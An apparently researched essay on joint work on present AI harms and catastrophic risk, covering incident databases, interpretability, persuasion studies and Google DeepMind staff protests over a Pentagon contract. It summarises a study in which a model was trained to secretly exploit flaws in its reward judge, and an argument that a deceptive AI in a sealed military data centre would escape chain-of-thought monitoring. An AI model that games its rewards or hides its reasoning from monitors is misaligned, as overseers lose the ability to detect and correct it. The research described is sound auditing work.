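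Voluntary incident databases can fill some of this gap. A contributor finds a report of harm, checks whether an AI system was involved, and records what happened and to whom. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", while the OECD's monitor lists hazards separately. Near misses matter for catastrophic risk because they may reveal a weakness before anyone dies.

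These databases depend on journalists, so they miss harms that nobody reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Discrimination rarely does either, because someone rejected for a job by a program usually never learns why. The databases are also a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because there are no earlier cases to count.

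To prevent further accidents, researchers need to analyze the causes of incidents as well as collect reports of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that this analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that companies report the most severe incidents within 24 hours and the mildest within 15 days, which would give analysts more information than news stories do.

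### Looking inside a model for bias and hidden goals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Samuel Marks has used interpretability to work on both present harm and catastrophic risk. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Marks asked language models to choose which job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black and female applicants, and instructions not to discriminate didn't reliably help.

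Karvonen and Marks then found patterns of internal activity that tracked race and gender, and held them at a neutral level while the model made its choices. The gap usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal: getting high scores from the automated judge that rated its answers, even by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams that knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data discovered the goal, while the team that could only talk to it failed. Methods like these might one day reveal that a powerful model only appears to share its developers' aims.

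The two projects use similar tools, but finding a hidden goal is harder than finding racial bias. Researchers testing for racial bias know what to look for and can check the result by changing the name on a CV and comparing the model's outputs. When they search for a hidden goal, they may not know what the goal is, and outside a staged exercise nobody knows the correct answer to check against. Probes can also pick up the wrong thing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research suggesting that probes meant to detect truthfulness may instead detect whether a sentence contains a negative.

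The overlap is also limited to harms caused by the model itself. Removing a race signal from the model won't help people who never saw the job advertised or who have no way to appeal.

### Why few researchers study people

Much of this work needs human participants, who are scarce in the field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline compared, researchers did fewer studies of people than the value they placed on them would suggest. Technical researchers saw less advantage in such studies than social researchers did and collaborated less across disciplines. Respondents preferred studying people in everyday settings rather than in a laboratory, which makes sense given how much weaker persuasion was in ordinary use.

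Lack of time was the biggest barrier to research with human participants, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some supervisors discouraged students from working with people. A theoretical researcher avoided it because she feared colleagues would dismiss it as "'woman' research". Non-profits and companies often lack an ethics board to approve such studies.

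Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so people who reject this kind of research are probably underrepresented. They also warn against "human-washing", their term for adding a few participants to make weak research look better grounded. A poor experiment on 50 people can mislead readers more than an honestly reported computer test.

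### Whether joint projects serve either aim well

The main argument against joint projects is that specialists achieve more. Suppose a year spent only on bias does 10 units of good, a year spent only on catastrophic risk does 10, and a year on a joint project does 6 for each. A researcher who values the units equally gets 12 from the joint project and 10 from either of the others. But if she values a unit of catastrophic risk reduction twice as much, the project on catastrophic risk alone is worth 20 and the joint one 18. With these numbers, the joint project is best only if she values neither aim more than 1.5 times as much as the other.

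Nobody seems to have measured how joint projects compare with specialised ones, but some of the evidence favours specialising. Goyal and colleagues found that different audits need different resources, and Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain didn't predict results in another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that keeping the fields apart can preserve useful differences between them. Joint projects make most sense when they can share the most demanding work, such as recruiting 5,000 people or negotiating access to a model, because adding a second question then takes little extra money or effort.

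Another worry is "safetywashing", presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability. A company could therefore improve its safety score just by training a larger model. The improvement may still be useful, but the company would have made it anyway to sell a better product.

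Persuasion tests carry almost the opposite risk, because the research itself can create a dangerous ability. Their scores would be hard to advertise as safety, since *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models persuade people more successfully, which makes a high score a warning. But in their experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a system to pick whichever of at least 12 draft replies seemed most likely to change a person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, roughly matching a far larger commercial model. Publishing the result warned regulators that limits on the biggest models won't be enough, but it also gave propagandists a method that works. The method used fairly standard techniques, so the warning was probably worth more than keeping it secret,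 but researchers should make that judgement before they publish.

### What someone with few resources can do

A junior researcher can start with topics that don't require access to a company's unreleased models, such as persuasion. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) repeated its main experiment on a second model with 115 people. Paying that many participants the paper's rate of $12 an hour for about 20 minutes each costs roughly $460, before the recruitment website's fees. A sample this small can show whether a large effect appears again in another model or language, but it can't detect subtle effects.

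A researcher could also test protections against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation makes people harder to persuade. She could check whether the warning also makes them distrust accurate advice, as some measures against misinformation do.

Larger studies usually need a senior partner and a grant. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, the models raised support for a policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chen and Le were doctoral candidates, but worked with a professor and had funding from Coefficient Giving. A student whose supervisor isn't interested could look for a second supervisor in psychology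 or law. A researcher outside a university will probably need a partner inside one to get ethical approval.

Researchers can do auditing and interpretability work on open-weight models, and some of the simulated auditors in Goyal and colleagues' study had only 500 adjustable parameters, few enough for any laptop. Results from open-weight models may not carry over to the most advanced closed models, but publishing the code lets someone with better access repeat the test.

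Incident reporting needs even less money. Volunteers do most of it, and a person who reads Swahili or Bengali could record cases that English-language databases miss. A small team could also use open-weight models to study AI agents in groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers connecting the two fields on that subject, so even a modest experiment could add something new.

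## What AI staff can do about their employers' conduct

People who work for an AI company may be able to influence whom it sells to, as well as what it builds. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to do this in 2026 but failed to stop the contract he most objected to. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, he called existential safety "a fork in the road for humanity's future". But he also spent months responding to killings by US officers and to a military contract, so his case helps test whether one person can act on both concerns.

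### Turner's campaign inside Google

In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he then looked into Google's business with the department. Google sold cloud services to the department's immigration agency through other firms, and the department listed Google among its suppliers of generative AI. Google replied to critics that the agents were merely using commercially available services.

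Turner wanted Google to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he doubted it would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit. He thought losing one star employee might matter more, so he wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly condemned Pretti's killing. Dean suggested emailing the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied, and Turner reports no change in Google's sales to the department.

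In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to remove the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. Turner feared that Google would accept what Anthropic had refused, and he made preventing that his main aim.

He looked for allies at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Yoshua Bengio's office declined to make a statement. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, told the audience that the association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. The poll never took place. According to Turner, the association's interim director gave several reasons, including that it needed more time and that Anthropic had now made its own statement.

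Turner had more success inside Google. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal without limits. In March Dean also signed a brief by outside experts supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind staff who signed it. The *New York Times* then reported that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. This was the clearest effect of Turner's campaign, though it was on the Pentagon rather than on his employer.

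Turner used his vacation days to write 25 pages of alternative contract terms. The terms would bar Google's AI from selecting and attacking targets without human control over each attack, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. Seven senior staff would review military contracts, and a yearly report to Google's AI staff would list the times management had overruled them. He included some less important terms for Google to bargain away. An expert on the law of AI in warfare told him the draft was "actually pretty good".

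Over lunch, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then messaged Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but told him an answer would take months. Within weeks, Google had signed a contract for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the government doesn't have to comply, Android Authority reported.

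Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left on 9 June with no other job. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) independently describes the contract and the revolt against it. But Turner is the only source for much of what we know about the private conversations, and he tells readers to take that into account.

He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and he infers from the weak terms that Dean never did. This is a guess, because Dean may have threatened to leave and failed to stop the deal, since the government had just punished the one company that refused. Dean left in August to found a start-up, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

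On 11 February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reported that internal records showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. So Google's own process could stop an obvious weapons project. A contract that lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose is harder to review, because Google may never learn how the model is used.

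### Whether he acted on both concerns

Turner's essay argues that the Pentagon deal also makes an AI takeover more likely, though it doesn't rank extinction against the killings. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Google can't read that text if the model runs in a sealed military data centre, and the military may have nobody trained to do it. A deceptive AI there would be poorly monitored and close to powerful people and equipment. This argument is plausible, though Turner is partly guessing how the military will run the system.

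The two concerns therefore largely coincided in the fight over the Pentagon contract, but not in the fight over immigration enforcement, which took time he could have spent on safety research. He probably lost little research time, because he campaigned for only a few months and still works on AI alignment independently. But he also lost his salary and his access to Google's unreleased models, and the lack of access could hamper his research for years.

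### What other protests achieved

The most successful protest at Google was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018 and about a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google let the contract lapse, dropped its bid for a separate $10 billion Pentagon contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both prohibitions less than seven years later, in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the military's.

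Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 followed a dispute over a research paper. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that an executive ordered her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. She said she would otherwise leave once her team was stable. Google rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

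Thousands of people signed a letter supporting Gebru, but Google didn't back down. In February 2021 it also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with her. Gebru had more effect outside the company. The dispute made the paper famous, and she founded an institute, where she now argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, as TIME reported. They also asked for a review of how military clients used DeepMind's technology and a new body to govern military use. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. In February 2025, it deleted its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

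About 600 Google employees signed the letter against the Pentagon deal in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents who gave their names. Google responded with a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the military. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android phones, then resigned. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) published part of his farewell note, in which he also accused management of abandoning its goal of carbon neutrality. His resignation drew press coverage but led to no reported change in policy.

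Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. According to a Chinese summary by 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military uses of AI and for developing superintelligence safely. Sofia Liguori left over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Her contract forbade her from ever disparaging DeepMind, but she spoke to reporters anyway. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is now preparing to amend that clause for people who have already signed it. The change won't affect any military contract, but it should make it easier for other critics to speak.

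### When to speak and when to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Managers listen more closely to someone who might leave, but if the people who care most leave first, few remain to object. For example, Liguori was part of a drive to unionise DeepMind but lost her place in it when she resigned shortly before the vote.

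Some invented numbers show why Turner looked for one powerful ally. Suppose managers expect that refusing a contract would lose them $500 million, including any government retaliation. A letter has 600 signatories, each with a 2% chance of leaving if management ignores it, and each departure would cost the company $5 million. The expected cost of ignoring the letter is

600 × 0.02 × $5 million = $60 million

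A chief scientist whose departure would cost $2 billion, and who has a 30% chance of leaving, adds $600 million to the company's expected cost. Only the scientist's threat is enough to change the decision. But a plan that relies on one person fails if that person won't act. Turner thought a group of star employees could fail too, because the company could offer each of them a large bonus to stay, and the group would collapse once a few accepted.

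Refusing was much riskier for Google in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could point out that it was hardly alone, as Fortune (2026) noted. The treatment of Anthropic also showed what might happen to a company that refused. A protest as large as the one over Maven might therefore have failed in 2026, even if the staff had cared just as much.

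Speaking up generally has the most effect before a decision, when managers can still change course without breaking a contract. A believable threat to leave is also most useful then. Turner resigned after Google had signed, too late to affect that deal, though the resignation may make managers more careful about the next one.

A public resignation can still inform outsiders, but its reach is unpredictable. According to Fortune, Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 had more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Someone who resigns mainly to be heard may get little attention.

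### Staying to do safety work

A safety researcher who thinks her employer is doing wrong may still have good reasons to stay. If the company is going to build very powerful AI anyway, someone has to test it, and outsiders usually can't see the models before release. Employees can also sign internal petitions and warn colleagues about a contract before the company signs it. Turner's campaign depended on his being an employee.

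Hassabis makes a similar case for working from within. After Google rejected his plan to make DeepMind partly independent, he decided to build trust with its leaders so he would be "at the table" when safety questions came up. He also argues that the world has become more dangerous and that AI companies need to work with democratic governments.

Turner answers that Hassabis was involved in the Pentagon deal and that it still contained no binding limits. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check that, and the same defence could be made however bad the contract was. Turner adds that a pledge loses its value if the people who signed it stay at the company after it does what the pledge ruled out. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself all pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

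Good work can also improve the image of a company that does harm elsewhere. Liguori, who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, says she now thinks of that work as "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Safety research can have the same effect, and it may also make a model reliable enough for an army to buy.

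People sometimes appeal to replaceability to argue for either staying or leaving. If the company could easily hire someone as good, a researcher's departure would hardly hurt it, and her staying would hardly make anyone safer. The harder she is to replace, the more her safety work and her threat to leave matter. Even if she is easy to replace, she is still responsible for what she personally helps to do, so the case for staying is much stronger for someone who tests models for deception than for someone who adapts them for targeting.

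An employee can guard against gradually lowering her standards by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a friend. Once a year, she could also list what the company did differently because she was there. If she has nothing to list two years in a row, her position probably gives her little influence.

### Acting together

A union can solve part of the problem with petitions, because its members can act together instead of each wondering who else will. In a spring 2026 ballot, 98% of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, though this doesn't show what staff outside the union thought. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. In November the union and a second one, Unite, asked a British government body to order a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By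 1 December the staff expected to vote soon.

Organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for instance on technology that lets armies automate killing. Google says the union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holiday. British law largely supports Google's position, because a union can force an unwilling employer to discuss only those subjects. The law also protects strikes over employment conditions but not purely political ones, so a strike against a military contract would be legally risky. The union would still give staff a safer way to organise, and managers who fear losing scarce researchers might agree to discuss more than the law requires.

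The same union could also press for action on catastrophic risk. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers seem to worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement in the US. Employees with different worries could make the same demands, such as a right to refuse dangerous work and an outside body that can check the company's claims.

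### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Turner's main complaint was that a lawful contract was immoral, and most of these laws don't cover that.

California's law on catastrophic risk, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing safety risks. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. The protection leaves out contractors and most engineers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with a model would probably have to rely on other laws.

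An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a supervisor. A federal law protects defence contractors' staff who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety connected with a Pentagon contract. It covers reports to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to a newspaper. Congress has been considering a bill specifically for AI whistleblowers since 2025, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 was still asking for such protection.

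British workers can report crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, and no contract can take that right away. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, but the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes.

### Who can afford the risk

The same protest can be fairly safe for one employee and ruinous for another, depending on their immigration status and savings. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled worker to an employer, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, however much they have saved. A citizen with a year's expenses in the bank can take much longer to find another job.

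Seniority helps too, because senior people are harder to replace and find new work more easily. Mayrhofer said he could afford to leave because he had a tenured university post, and he didn't blame colleagues who stayed. Young's view that responsibility grows with power and privilege implies that Dean had a much stronger duty to act than a new engineer on a visa. But senior staff may also have millions of dollars in unvested shares, which gives them a strong motive to find reasons to stay.

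Disruptive protest carries the greatest risk. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Copying files is also dangerous. Mitchell used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, and Google cited the removal of confidential documents as one reason for firing her. It's safer to see an employment lawyer before taking documents, ideally one the company doesn't pay.

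A junior employee on a visa can still join a union, sign an internal letter with many others, or ask to move off a project. She can also look for another visa sponsor before speaking publicly.

### How often protest works

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often staff protests about AI succeed. Most known cases reached the press, so the record leaves out quiet successes and people who gave up early. Of the three large letters at Google about military work, in 2018, 2024 and 2026, only the first visibly changed a contract. Three cases at one company are too few to establish a general rate.

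Research on other causes gives some guidance. In *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), the sociologist Nicole Raeburn found that most large American companies that adopted equal benefits for same-sex partners did so after gay and lesbian employees organised to demand them. This is good evidence that staff can change policy, but those benefits were fairly cheap and no powerful customer was threatening to punish companies for offering them. The sociologist Brayden King found that companies conceded to consumer boycotts more often when the press covered the boycott heavily and when the company's reputation was already declining.

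Staff who object to an AI contract can therefore expect better odds when the company loses little by yielding, as with DeepMind's lifelong gag clause. Their odds are much worse when a government badly wants the contract and rivals have already signed similar ones. They may then do more good by pressing for a law that binds every company, since no single employer would lose business by complying. Turner reached a similar conclusion in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, arguing that society can't rely on ethical people standing firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.
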